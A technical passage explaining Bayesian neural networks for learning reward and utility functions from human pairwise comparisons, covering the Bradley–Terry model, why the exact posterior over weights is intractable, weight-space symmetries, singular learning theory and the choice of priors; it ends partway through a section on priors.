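# Bayesian neural networks for learning reward and utility functions

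## Learning a utility function from comparisons, and what a distribution over weights adds

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed value for each. Bayes' rule updates this distribution when data arrive. Engineers use such networks when they need to know how far to trust a prediction, for example when learning what people want. In that case, the network represents a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. Nobody can write down the utility function for a good answer to a medical question or a comfortable way to drive a car, so researchers estimate it from people's judgements. The distribution over the weights then represents how much uncertainty about the utility function remains after those judgements.

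A *reward model* is a learned estimate of a utility function, usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training large language models, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. A simpler variant draws several answers from the language model without changing it and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods optimize the estimated utility, so they favor any outcome the reward model overrates.

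### From comparisons to numbers

People find it hard to put a number on an outcome but fairly easy to say which of two they prefer, so most reward models start from pairwise comparisons. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each answer gives at most one bit of information, so learning a reward model can take thousands of questions.

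If people were perfectly consistent, someone would choose A over B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Real people slip, hesitate and disagree with one another. The usual repair is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from match results:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap in utility of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Only gaps enter the formula. Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, so comparisons can never fix the zero point of the scale. Nor does the gap straightforwardly measure how much anyone cares; it measures how reliably people pick one option over the other. (Zhou and Biyik, like many others, multiply the gap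 by a constant β to allow for more or less erratic annotators. Comparisons alone cannot separate a large β from large utilities.)

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which the formula holds for answers from a language model. Every answer has a single true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias added, and picks the answer that then looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a Gaussian distribution, the result is the older Thurstone model, which has the cumulative normal curve in place of σ. Under these assumptions, a 60–40 split among annotators is random variation around one shared utility function. This is a strong assumption, because people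 may simply want different things, and it matters below because the model does not learn differences that it treats as noise.

Training a reward model means choosing weights w that make the observed choices probable. Write u_w for the utility function that the network computes with weights w, and A_i for the option that the person chose over B_i in the i-th of n comparisons. The training loss is

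loss(w) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ(u_w(A_i) − u_w(B_i))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the network scores the chosen option 2 units above the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen option 2 units below. Training therefore adjusts the network most for comparisons it gets badly wrong, and hardly at all for those it already gets right by a wide margin.

Reward modelling typically has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each outcome, as a sports league does for its teams. Sun and colleagues note that recovering N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A public leaderboard that ranks language models by human votes had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 of them. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, which gives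 only N/2 comparisons for N answers. The system also needs scores for answers that no one has compared yet. A network estimates scores from features that the answers share, so comparisons of some answers inform the scores of others. How they do so depends on the network's weights, which the comparisons may not fully determine.

### One setting of the weights, or a distribution over them

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. In a reward model, the input is an outcome, such as a question with an answer or a stretch of robot motion, and the output is one number. Ordinary training starts from random weights, measures the loss on some of the comparisons, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a small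 step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. It produces one setting of the weights, a *point estimate*, and hence one utility function. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, points out that a reward model that outputs single scores leaves out the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite set of comparisons.

The Bayesian alternative keeps every setting in play and weights each by its probability. It needs a *prior* p(w), the distribution over weights assumed before any data, and a *likelihood* p(D | w), the probability of the observed data D under given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after the data:

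p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

For comparisons, the likelihood is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the choices that people made. Its logarithm is the training loss multiplied by −n, so the Bayesian calculation uses the comparisons in the same form as ordinary training. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, its logarithm acts as a penalty on large weights, which engineers already add to the loss as weight decay. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore searches for the single most probable setting of the weights under the posterior, called the *MAP estimate* (for "maximum a posteriori"), while a Bayesian neural network keeps the whole posterior.

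The denominator p(D) is the *evidence*, the integral of likelihood times prior over all possible weights. It makes the posterior sum to one, and for a deep network nobody can compute it, which is the main practical obstacle to everything that follows. Predictions come from a second integral, the *posterior predictive*:

P(a person prefers A to B | D) = ∫ σ(u_w(A) − u_w(B)) p(w | D) dw

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) describes this average as the output of an infinite collection of networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. In practice, one draws a finite number of weight settings from an approximate posterior and averages their outputs. The average is close to a single network's output where plausible settings agree, and moves towards one half where they disagree.

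### A worked example with two features

A reward model with only two weights is enough to show what the posterior adds. Suppose two numbers describe each answer from a chatbot, its length x₁ and its accuracy x₂, and utility is a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose also that in every training pair the better answer is one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the other. The gap in utility is then w₁ + w₂ in every pair. If people chose the better answer in 88 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting value of w₁ + w₂ is log(88/12), or about 2.

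The comparisons determine only the sum of the weights. The setting (2, 0), where people care only about length, fits them exactly as well as (0, 2), where people care only about accuracy. The settings (1, 1) and (5, −3) fit equally well too. If a new answer is one unit longer than the old one and one unit less accurate, its utility differs by w₁ − w₂. This difference is +2 under (2, 0), so the model predicts that people will prefer the new answer 88% of the time, but it is −2 under (0, 2), which lowers the prediction to 12%.

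Ordinary training returns one of these solutions, depending on its random starting point. Every training pair changes both features equally, so every step moves both weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ stays at its initial value. A run that starts from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), and one that starts from (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). Both reach the lowest possible loss, and neither result indicates that the other exists. Adding weight decay makes the result repeatable but not much more informative. The penalty favours the shortest weight vector, near (1, 1), which gives the padded answer a change in utility of 0, so a reader would conclude that people are indifferent.

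Suppose the weights have independent Gaussian priors, each with mean 0 and variance 2. The sum w₁ + w₂ and the difference w₁ − w₂ are then independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The likelihood involves only the sum, so the comparisons don't change the distribution of the difference. After the 100 comparisons, the sum has a mean close to 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.3, while the difference still has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Ten thousand more comparisons of the same kind would shrink the standard deviation of the sum to about 0.03 but leave that of the difference at 2. Averaged over this posterior, the probability that people prefer the padded answer is one half, the same as with weights (1, 1), but the posterior also gives a spread for the difference that covers both +2 and −2.

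(The spread of 2 comes entirely from the prior. Someone who had assumed a variance of 200 per weight would report a spread of 20. In the directions that the data do not reach, the posterior is only as good as the prior, which is one reason why the choice of prior takes up so much of the literature.)

Real reward models have the same problem, though it is harder to see. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave a small example in which an agent moves among four states and keeps returning to one of them. That state might have a high reward, but the route also leads with some probability to two others, and a high reward at either would explain the same behaviour. They argued that there is too little information to identify a single reward function, so a probability distribution is needed to represent the remaining uncertainty.

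### Ignorance and noise

A reward model can predict one half for two reasons. In the example, the training data don't separate length from accuracy. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little data, and a few comparisons between long inaccurate answers and short accurate ones would remove most of it. The right prediction is also one half when a thousand people have compared two particular answers and split evenly, but asking another thousand people will not change it. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, or noise in people's answers. In the Bayesian calculation, the spread of u_w(A) − u_w(B) across the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty, while the curve σ accounts for the noise that would remain if we knew the weights exactly. A single network has only σ, so we cannot tell from a prediction near one half which kind of uncertainty produced it.

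Some methods model each kind of uncertainty separately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable for the ambiguity in the preference data and treats the weights of the network's final layer as another, for uncertainty about the model itself. In the robot experiments in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) ask people to rate their confidence in each choice on a four-step scale from "very confident" to "very uncertain". The rating sets how much noise the likelihood allows for that choice.

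*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as noise under one choice of model and features and as ignorance under another. For example, if doctors prefer terse answers and patients prefer gentle ones, a reward model with no information about who gave each preference can only treat the disagreement as noise. With that information, it can learn how the two groups differ. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given model and set of features, and low epistemic uncertainty does not prove that the model has captured what people want.

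Researchers want to use epistemic uncertainty for three purposes. A system can learn from fewer questions by picking the comparisons whose answers would narrow the posterior most. It can be cautious by marking down outcomes whose reward is uncertain before it optimises. It can also defer to a person when the plausible utility functions disagree about a decision. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when an agent has to act on what it already knows, the behaviour that minimises expected loss is the best behaviour for the average reward function under the posterior, so the spread around that average makes no difference. The spread matters once the agent can ask questions or defer to a person, or when its designers have reason to distrust the posterior itself.

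### Why use a neural network

Nothing in the argument so far requires a neural network, and two simpler kinds of model make the Bayesian part much easier.

A linear utility function, like the one in the example, is a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. With such a function, the Bradley–Terry model becomes logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, which is a well-understood method. There are few weights, the log likelihood has no separate local peaks, and sampling from the posterior takes little computation. Much of the early work on choosing questions well used linear models for these reasons. However, the designer has to choose the right features in advance, and a weighted sum cannot express a preference that depends on circumstances, such as wanting detail in a legal opinion and brevity in an emergency, unless the designer added a feature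 for that dependence.

A *Gaussian process* puts the distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. It gives the utilities of any finite list of outcomes a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two outcomes are correlated. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) uses a kernel that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two outcomes grows. The function can then take almost any smooth shape. Far from every outcome in the data, the kernel is near 0 and the variance returns to its prior value, as it should. The paper also proves that, for comparisons with Gaussian noise, finding the most probable utilities is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse local optimum. Peng and colleagues prefer Gaussian processes to neural networks for their interpretability, their reliability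 and the small number of answers they need. They have small problems in mind, such as a robot learning which room temperature a user likes.

Two problems arise at larger scale. First, computation time grows with the cube of the number of distinct outcomes, so going from a thousand outcomes to a hundred thousand multiplies the work by a million, though faster approximations exist. Second, the kernel needs a sensible measure of distance between outcomes. Defining one is trivial for room temperatures but is most of the difficulty for essays, since adding a single "not" can reverse a paragraph's value while leaving it very close to the original by any simple measure.

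A neural network learns its own features from raw text, images or motion, and it trains on very large sets of comparisons. But it lacks most of what made the other two convenient. Neal pointed out in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis and then a book in 1996, that integrating over the posterior is computationally very demanding and that the prior over the weights "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". A designer may have a fair idea of how quickly utility should change with the length of an answer, but no idea what value a particular weight should have.

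### Where the idea came from

The Bayesian treatment of neural networks dates from the early 1990s. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs. He compared models using the evidence, which automatically penalises models that are more flexible than the data justify. In a companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), he argued that a classifier's output should be an average over the posterior, which he approximated by "moderating" the output of the most probable network. He also derived a criterion for choosing which data to collect, a forerunner of the methods now used to choose which questions to ask people. Neal then found priors that behave sensibly as a network grows without limit, some of which become Gaussian processes, and sampled the posterior with a Markov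 chain Monte Carlo method based on the simulation of moving particles.

Chu and Ghahramani brought the Bayesian approach to preferences in 2005, with a model of pairwise comparisons. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) still builds on their model. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir introduced a version that learns from behaviour. They assumed that an expert takes an action with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the long-run reward of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α is the degree of confidence in the expert. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with αQ in place of utility.

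Preference learning was slow to adopt Bayesian neural networks. Zhou and Biyik write that Bayesian methods have succeeded with linear and Gaussian-process reward models but have not spread widely to neural ones, because the usual rules for choosing questions require samples from a distribution over a very large number of weights. Neural reward models have mostly relied instead on ensembles, which are several networks trained separately, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to measure how the output varies.

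## Why the exact posterior over the weights cannot be computed

Bayes' rule defines the posterior over a network's weights, but computing it is hard for several separate reasons. Researchers mostly agree on these reasons, even when they disagree about what to do next. To separate the obstacles, this section starts with a model that can be solved on paper and then changes one thing at a time.

### Ratings and a linear utility

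Suppose people rate outcomes with numbers instead of comparing them, and that utility is a weighted sum of features, u(x) = w·x. Each rating y_i is the true utility of outcome x_i plus Gaussian noise with variance s². The weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance τ². The posterior is then also a Gaussian:

covariance S = (I/τ² + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ / s²)⁻¹

mean m = S Σ_i x_i y_i / s²

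(I is the identity matrix, and x_i x_iᵀ is the square table of products between the features of outcome i.)

This works because the logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic function. The log prior and the log likelihood of each rating are both quadratic in w, so their sum is also quadratic, and its exponential is again a Gaussian. A prior that keeps its form in this way is *conjugate* to the likelihood. For example, suppose a single weight has the prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. After one rating of 1 for an outcome whose feature is 1, with noise of variance 1, the posterior is N(0.5, 0.5).

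The other quantities one might want also have formulas. The ratings are jointly Gaussian under the model, so the evidence is the density of a known Gaussian at the observed ratings. The utility of a new outcome x has mean m·x and variance xᵀSx. S does not depend on the ratings y_i, so a designer can calculate how much a planned rating will reduce the uncertainty before anyone gives it. Most of the computation goes into inverting a matrix with one row per feature.

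### Replacing ratings with comparisons

Now keep the single weight and its N(0, 1) prior, but replace the rating with a comparison. Someone preferred the option whose feature was one unit larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model the posterior is

p(w | D) ∝ exp(−w²/2) · σ(w)

The logarithm of the logistic function σ is not quadratic. It rises almost linearly when w is very negative and flattens out near 0 when w is large, so the product of σ and a Gaussian prior is not Gaussian. With n comparisons there are n logistic factors, each with its own feature difference, and the integral of their product with a Gaussian has no general closed form. The evidence for a single comparison is exactly ½, because by symmetry both answers are equally likely beforehand. With two comparisons, calculating the probability that people choose the larger option both times (about 0.293) already requires numerical integration.

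In one dimension, numerical integration is easy, and it gives a posterior mean of about 0.41 and a variance of about 0.83. The Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian at the posterior's peak and matches its curvature there, comes very close. The peak is where w = σ(−w), which gives w = 0.40. The curvature there is 1 + σ(w)σ(−w) = 1.24, so the variance is 1/1.24 = 0.81. Both distributions give a probability of about 0.59 that the next such comparison will go the same way.

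So little is lost because the curvature of the log posterior is nearly constant. The prior contributes 1 everywhere and the logistic factor adds between 0 and ¼, so the total stays between 1 and 1.25. More generally, log σ is concave in the weights for every linear utility, however many weights it has. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so the posterior has a single peak, which any competent optimiser will find from any starting point.

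One way to improve on the Laplace approximation is to replace σ with the cumulative normal curve of the Thurstone model. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* (2018) proved that a Gaussian prior then gives a posterior from a known family of skewed Gaussians, the unified skew-normals. In the one-weight example with noise of variance 1, the posterior mean becomes exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56. Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues (2022) extended the result to a wider class of models in *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions*. For decades, such posteriors had not seemed to belong to any known class. However, the evidence is now the probability that n correlated Gaussian variables are all positive, which is hard to calculate when n is large. The 2018 paper recommends its method for problems with many features and a small to moderate number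 of observations, whereas UltraFeedback, a common dataset for training reward models, has about 62,000 comparisons.

*Bayesian inference for logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables* (2012) keeps the logistic curve and adds one auxiliary random variable per observation. Given those variables, the posterior over the weights is exactly Gaussian. A program can therefore alternate between drawing the weights and drawing the auxiliary variables, and in the long run the weight draws follow the true posterior. The method produces samples from the posterior rather than a formula for it, and it requires a utility that is linear in the weights.

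Comparisons alone are thus enough to rule out a general closed form, but for a linear utility the damage is mild.

### Adding a layer

Depth does more harm. The smallest deep network has two layers with one unit each and no nonlinearity:

u(x) = a·b·x

It can represent exactly the same utility functions as the single weight w, since only the product ab matters. Give a and b independent N(0, 1) priors, and suppose that people made ten comparisons at a feature difference of 1 and chose the larger option every time. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

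−(a² + b²)/2 + 10 log σ(ab)

Setting the slope of the log posterior to zero in both directions gives a = 10 σ(−ab) b and b = 10 σ(−ab) a. One solution is a = b = 0. Any other solution requires a = b and σ(−ab) = 1/10, so ab = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and a = b = ±√(ln 9) ≈ ±1.48. The point at zero, between these two solutions, is a saddle because the log posterior rises from there along the line a = b and falls along a = −b.

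| Weights (a, b) | Utility gap ab | Predicted chance of choosing the larger option | Density relative to a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.48, 1.48) | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1 |
| (−1.48, −1.48) | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

Flipping the signs of both weights leaves their product unchanged, so the posterior is symmetric and each weight has a mean of zero. A network with those mean weights gives every outcome a utility of 0, so it encodes no preference even though all ten comparisons went the same way. Averaging the predictions over the same posterior, as Bayes' rule requires, gives a probability of about 0.87 that the next comparison will go that way too. In a deep network, averaging the weights can lose preference information that averaging the utilities preserves.

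A Laplace approximation at one of the peaks avoids this problem. It estimates the evidence at about 0.014, half of the true value of 0.028, because it misses the other peak. This does not harm predictions, since both peaks make the same ones, but it would matter when using the evidence to compare two models with different numbers of equivalent peaks.

Depth alone is enough to make the formula fail, even when the data are ratings rather than comparisons. Suppose someone gives a single rating of 2 to an outcome with feature 1, with noise of variance 1. The exponent now contains (2 − ab)², which includes the fourth-degree term a²b², so the posterior is not Gaussian. It still has two peaks, at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1.

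Linear networks are a notable but narrow exception. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, derived exact expressions for the evidence and the predictions of linear networks of any depth and width. Their derivation requires one output, squared error and noiseless data that the network fits exactly, and the expressions involve an exotic family called Meijer-G functions. The result does not cover reward models, which have nonlinear layers and learn from noisy comparisons.

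The analysis also shows that depth affects the example of length and accuracy. With a linear utility, the comparisons left the spread of the untested difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged from the prior. In a deep linear network, the weights on different features are products that share factors, so they are no longer independent under the prior. If the tested direction has a large weight, the untested ones probably do too. The data therefore change the spread even in untested directions, but they still don't show whether people prefer the longer or the more accurate answer.

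### From two peaks to 10¹⁷⁸

A larger network has many more copies of each peak. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer only adds up the units' outputs and the order doesn't matter. A layer of M units has M! possible orders. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) gives the product of these factorials over all the hidden layers as a lower bound on the number of equivalent weight settings. For a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the bound is (64!)², or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷⁸. If the activation function changes sign with its input, as tanh does, each unit also has the sign flip that a and b had, and the count exceeds 10²¹⁶.

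Rochussen (2024) points out in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the usual priors are symmetric too, so these equivalent settings produce identically shaped peaks. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained a network with two hidden units 10,000 times and plotted the resulting output weights. The main cluster appeared twice, as a mirror image of itself. They also showed that within a layer every unit's weights have the same distribution under the posterior. Averaging the 64-unit network's weights over the exact posterior would therefore give all 64 units in a layer identical weights.

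The copies are harmless to any method that stays near one of them, but they cause problems for methods that fit one broad Gaussian to the whole posterior. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) examines variational inference, which picks the member of a simple family of distributions closest to the posterior. With a single-peaked family, the fit can end up between equivalent peaks, at a higher-dimensional version of the saddle at zero, and the predictions get worse.

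Other peaks correspond to different functions. For example, separate training runs can produce one reward model that relies on length and another that relies on accuracy. A Bayesian reward model is supposed to represent these differences, which have to be found among all the duplicates.

A computer can approximate the integral by summing over a grid of weight values only when there are few weights. With ten values per weight, two weights give a grid of 100 points, and d weights give 10^d. The network with two layers of 64 units, if it has ten input features and one output, has 4,800 weights excluding bias terms, so the same coarse grid would need 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ evaluations. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a doctoral thesis, gives this as one of two reasons why the integral is intractable. The other is that the nonlinear layers make it impossible to integrate out the weights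 analytically.

Averaging the likelihoods of weights drawn from the prior gives the evidence in principle, but it works little better than a grid because nearly all of the integral comes from weights that would practically never be drawn. Suppose a trained reward model has an average loss of 0.5 over 10,000 comparisons, while a typical random network has a loss of 0.69, no better than coin-flipping. The data are then more than 10⁸⁰⁰ times as probable under the trained weights as under the random ones.

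*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares this problem to exact inference in graphical models, which is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist. The comparison is suggestive but proves nothing about a particular neural network. As described above, the exact posterior over a neural network's weights cannot be computed because no formula exists and the integral would take too much computation.

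### Valleys with flat floors

Many of the peaks are continuous surfaces rather than isolated points. Suppose a hidden unit uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight keeps its contribution the same. Any other positive factor works too, so a continuous range of weight settings computes the same function.

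A Gaussian prior penalises large weights, so among the weight settings that compute the same function, it favours the one with the smallest total squared weight. In practice, training may not reach that setting. Laurent and colleagues trained networks of 392 weights with weight decay, which applies the same penalty, and none reached it.

Some flat directions in the likelihood remain flat in the posterior. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses networks with more units than the true function needs. In such a network, a ReLU unit can be split into two copies, one with all the original weights multiplied by √c and the other with them multiplied by √(1 − c), for any c between 0 and 1. The copies contribute fractions c and 1 − c of the original output, so the function is unchanged and no amount of data can determine c. The sum of the squared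 weights is also unchanged, so a Gaussian prior gives every split the same density.

Rügamer generated data from a known network with five hidden units and fitted Bayesian networks of the same size and larger. For the network of the same size, the predictions converged on the true function as the data grew to about 16,000 observations, but the total variance of the weights stayed level because the posterior still covered all the reordered copies. In the larger networks, the splits also followed the distribution that his theory predicted. The posterior over the weights can therefore be wide even when the utility function is nearly certain. A reward model's uncertainty is better measured by the spread of u_w(A) − u_w(B) than by the variance of the individual weights.

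Flat directions also undermine the standard approximation, the Laplace method. It assumes that the loss around its minimum is shaped like a bowl, and it calculates the bowl's width from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a flat direction the second derivative is zero, so the determinant of the Hessian is also zero, and the formula for the bowl's volume requires dividing by zero. Neural networks are *singular* models, the statistical term for models that are not *regular*. In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions and the Hessian is invertible.

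Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, replaces the bowl with a more general measure of volume. Take the two-layer network u(x) = abx, and suppose people are indifferent to the feature, so the true utility gap is 0. For small values of ab, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about (ab)²/8. Apart from the constant factor, this is K(a, b) = a²b², the example Levine (2026) works through in *Math for AI safety*. The settings that minimize the loss form a cross, made up of the two axes a = 0 and b = 0, rather than a single point.

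Now ask what share of the square from −1 to 1 in each weight has K below some small ε. For ε = 0.0001, the region around the cross takes up 5.6% of the square. An ordinary bowl, K = a² + b², would take up 0.008%, about 700 times less. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume in the general case behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is its multiplicity, a whole number. For a bowl in d dimensions, the region is a ball with a radius proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. For the cross, λ is ½ instead of 1, and m = 2. In a singular model λ is never above d/2 and is often well below it, which means that good settings are far more plentiful than the number of weights suggests.

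The volume matters because it sets the evidence. After n comparisons, the posterior has most of its probability where the expected loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum, so the evidence shrinks in step with V(1/n). Watanabe proved that for large n

−log p(D) = nS_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

where nS_n is the score that the true probabilities themselves would earn on the data. The Laplace approximation has (d/2) log n in place of the two terms with λ and m. For the cross and 10,000 comparisons, that penalty is 9.2, while the correct one is 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. The same λ governs the accuracy of the averaged predictions, whose expected error is about λ/n.

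*Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls the Laplace approximation "egregiously inappropriate" for singular models and criticizes its comeback in Bayesian deep learning. The criticism is fair when the approximation is used to estimate the evidence of a whole network. But Watanabe's theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the truth exactly, so it does not give the size of the error in a given reward model. Users of the approximation also add the prior's curvature to the Hessian, which makes the determinant positive again. In large models, they usually apply the approximation to only some of the weights. If those weights are a final linear layer, there is a single peak, as described earlier. A low-rank adapter, however, is a product of two small matrices, so it has the same kind of flat directions as a and b.

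Sampling algorithms run into the flat valleys as well. A Langevin sampler moves the weights a short way up the slope of the log posterior and adds random noise:

w_new = w + (h/2) · ∇ log p(w | D) + √h · noise

A gradient-based sampler with a small step size h should eventually visit weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The proofs assume that the slope of the log likelihood grows at most linearly with the weights. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that this assumption fails for deep linear networks that learn from ratings. With N layers, the log likelihood is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so even with two layers its slope grows with the cube of the weights.

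The sampler can diverge in the two-weight network. Suppose the data are a single rating of 0, with noise of variance 1, and the sampler has reached a = b = 25 with h = 0.01. The slope there is so steep that the next step takes both weights to about −53, the one after that to about 700, and the third beyond −1.7 million. Comparisons produce smaller slopes, since log σ falls only linearly when the network is badly wrong. But with three layers, u(x) = abcx, the slope still grows with the square of the weights, and the proofs don't apply.

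People avoid starting a sampler at 25 when they can, and the lack of a guarantee does not show that samplers fail near a good solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that Langevin-type samplers recovered useful information about the local shape of the posterior in networks with up to about 100 million weights. They consider it an open theoretical problem why these samplers work.

### The constant that comparisons never reveal

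The obstacles above come mostly from the network, but another comes from the Bradley–Terry model and would remain even if the network caused no problems. Comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to every reward, and in a Bayesian model the data never change that constant's distribution.

If two answers A and B have independent N(0, 1) priors on their utilities, the sum u(A) + u(B) and the difference u(A) − u(B) are independent, each with variance 2. Comparisons give information only about the difference. After a million comparisons, the difference may be known almost exactly, but the sum still has variance 2. So however many comparisons are collected, the variance of each utility never falls below ½ (a standard deviation of 0.71). The two utilities also become almost perfectly correlated, so if A is better than expected, B is too.

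*Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) states the same fact for the original form of the model, in which each item has a positive strength and its utility is the logarithm of that strength. Under the priors used there, the posterior is the product of a distribution over the relative strengths, which the data update, and a distribution over the overall scale, which stays the same as the prior.

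Statisticians remove the ambiguity in several ways. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the two usual constraints, which are to make all the utilities sum to zero or to set one chosen item's utility to zero. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the first. A prior can also constrain the utilities less strictly. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses the prior's mean and standard deviation to keep them near a definite level, which makes the model usable but means that the level comes from the prior.

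Reward models for language have a larger version of the problem. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same question, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer about tax law and subtracting 3 from every answer about cooking would not change the probability of the observed choices. There is a free constant for every question, not just one overall. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires a chain of comparisons linking every pair of items, and no such chain links answers to different questions. Only the weights shared between questions tie their scales together, and how they do so depends on the architecture and the prior.

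*RewardUQ* warns that a constant added to all of a model's rewards can badly distort uncertainty estimates based on the spread of a single answer's reward, and that practitioners often overlook this. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. Both models imply the same preference, because the gap is 2 in each, yet the standard deviation of each answer's reward across the two models is about 7. For ensembles, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each compared pair's rewards towards zero. One can also measure the uncertainty of the gap between two answers to the same question, since the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

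### What a computer can still calculate

The evidence is a single number that does not depend on w, and many calculations never need it. To compare two settings of the weights, divide one posterior density by the other:

p(w′ | D) / p(w | D) = [p(D | w′) p(w′)] / [p(D | w) p(w)]

The evidence cancels in the ratio of the posterior densities at two settings of the weights. This leaves the likelihood, which takes one pass through the data, and the prior, which is usually trivial to compute. The saddle's height in the table above, 0.025 of a peak's, could therefore be calculated without an integral. The gradient of the log posterior doesn't require the evidence either. The log evidence is constant with respect to the weights, so the gradient is that of the log likelihood plus that of the log prior. Ordinary training already computes this gradient, with a small multiple of the computation needed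 to evaluate the loss, and can estimate it from a random subset of the comparisons.

*Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) bases its argument for sampling on this. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods use the ratio, the gradient or both to produce settings of the weights whose predictions one can average. If the M settings are independent draws from the true posterior, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, whatever the number of weights. A few dozen good draws could be enough for many purposes, but good draws are harder to get when the network has many weights.

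Ratios and gradients give the relative height and slope of the posterior at chosen points, but the probability of a region also depends on its volume. Suppose one peak is a million times as high as another, but the lower peak is twice as wide along each of 100 weights. The lower peak has about 10³⁰ times the volume, and therefore about 10²⁴ times the probability. MAP optimisation would still select the higher peak.

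## How priors over the weights are chosen

The ratios and gradients that a computer can calculate both contain the prior p(w), so a designer has to choose a prior before any approximation can start. Many researchers keep the simplest option, which gives each weight its own Gaussian with mean zero, and think it works better than its reputation suggests. Critics reply that nobody has beliefs about individual weights, and they judge a prior by the functions that weights drawn from it produce, which in a reward model are guesses about what people want.

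### Weight decay is already a prior

Training with weight decay finds the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, and the strength of the decay fixes the prior's variance. If every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the MAP estimate minimises

Σ_i −log σ(u_w(A_i) − u_w(B_i)) + λ‖w‖², with λ = 1/(2τ²)

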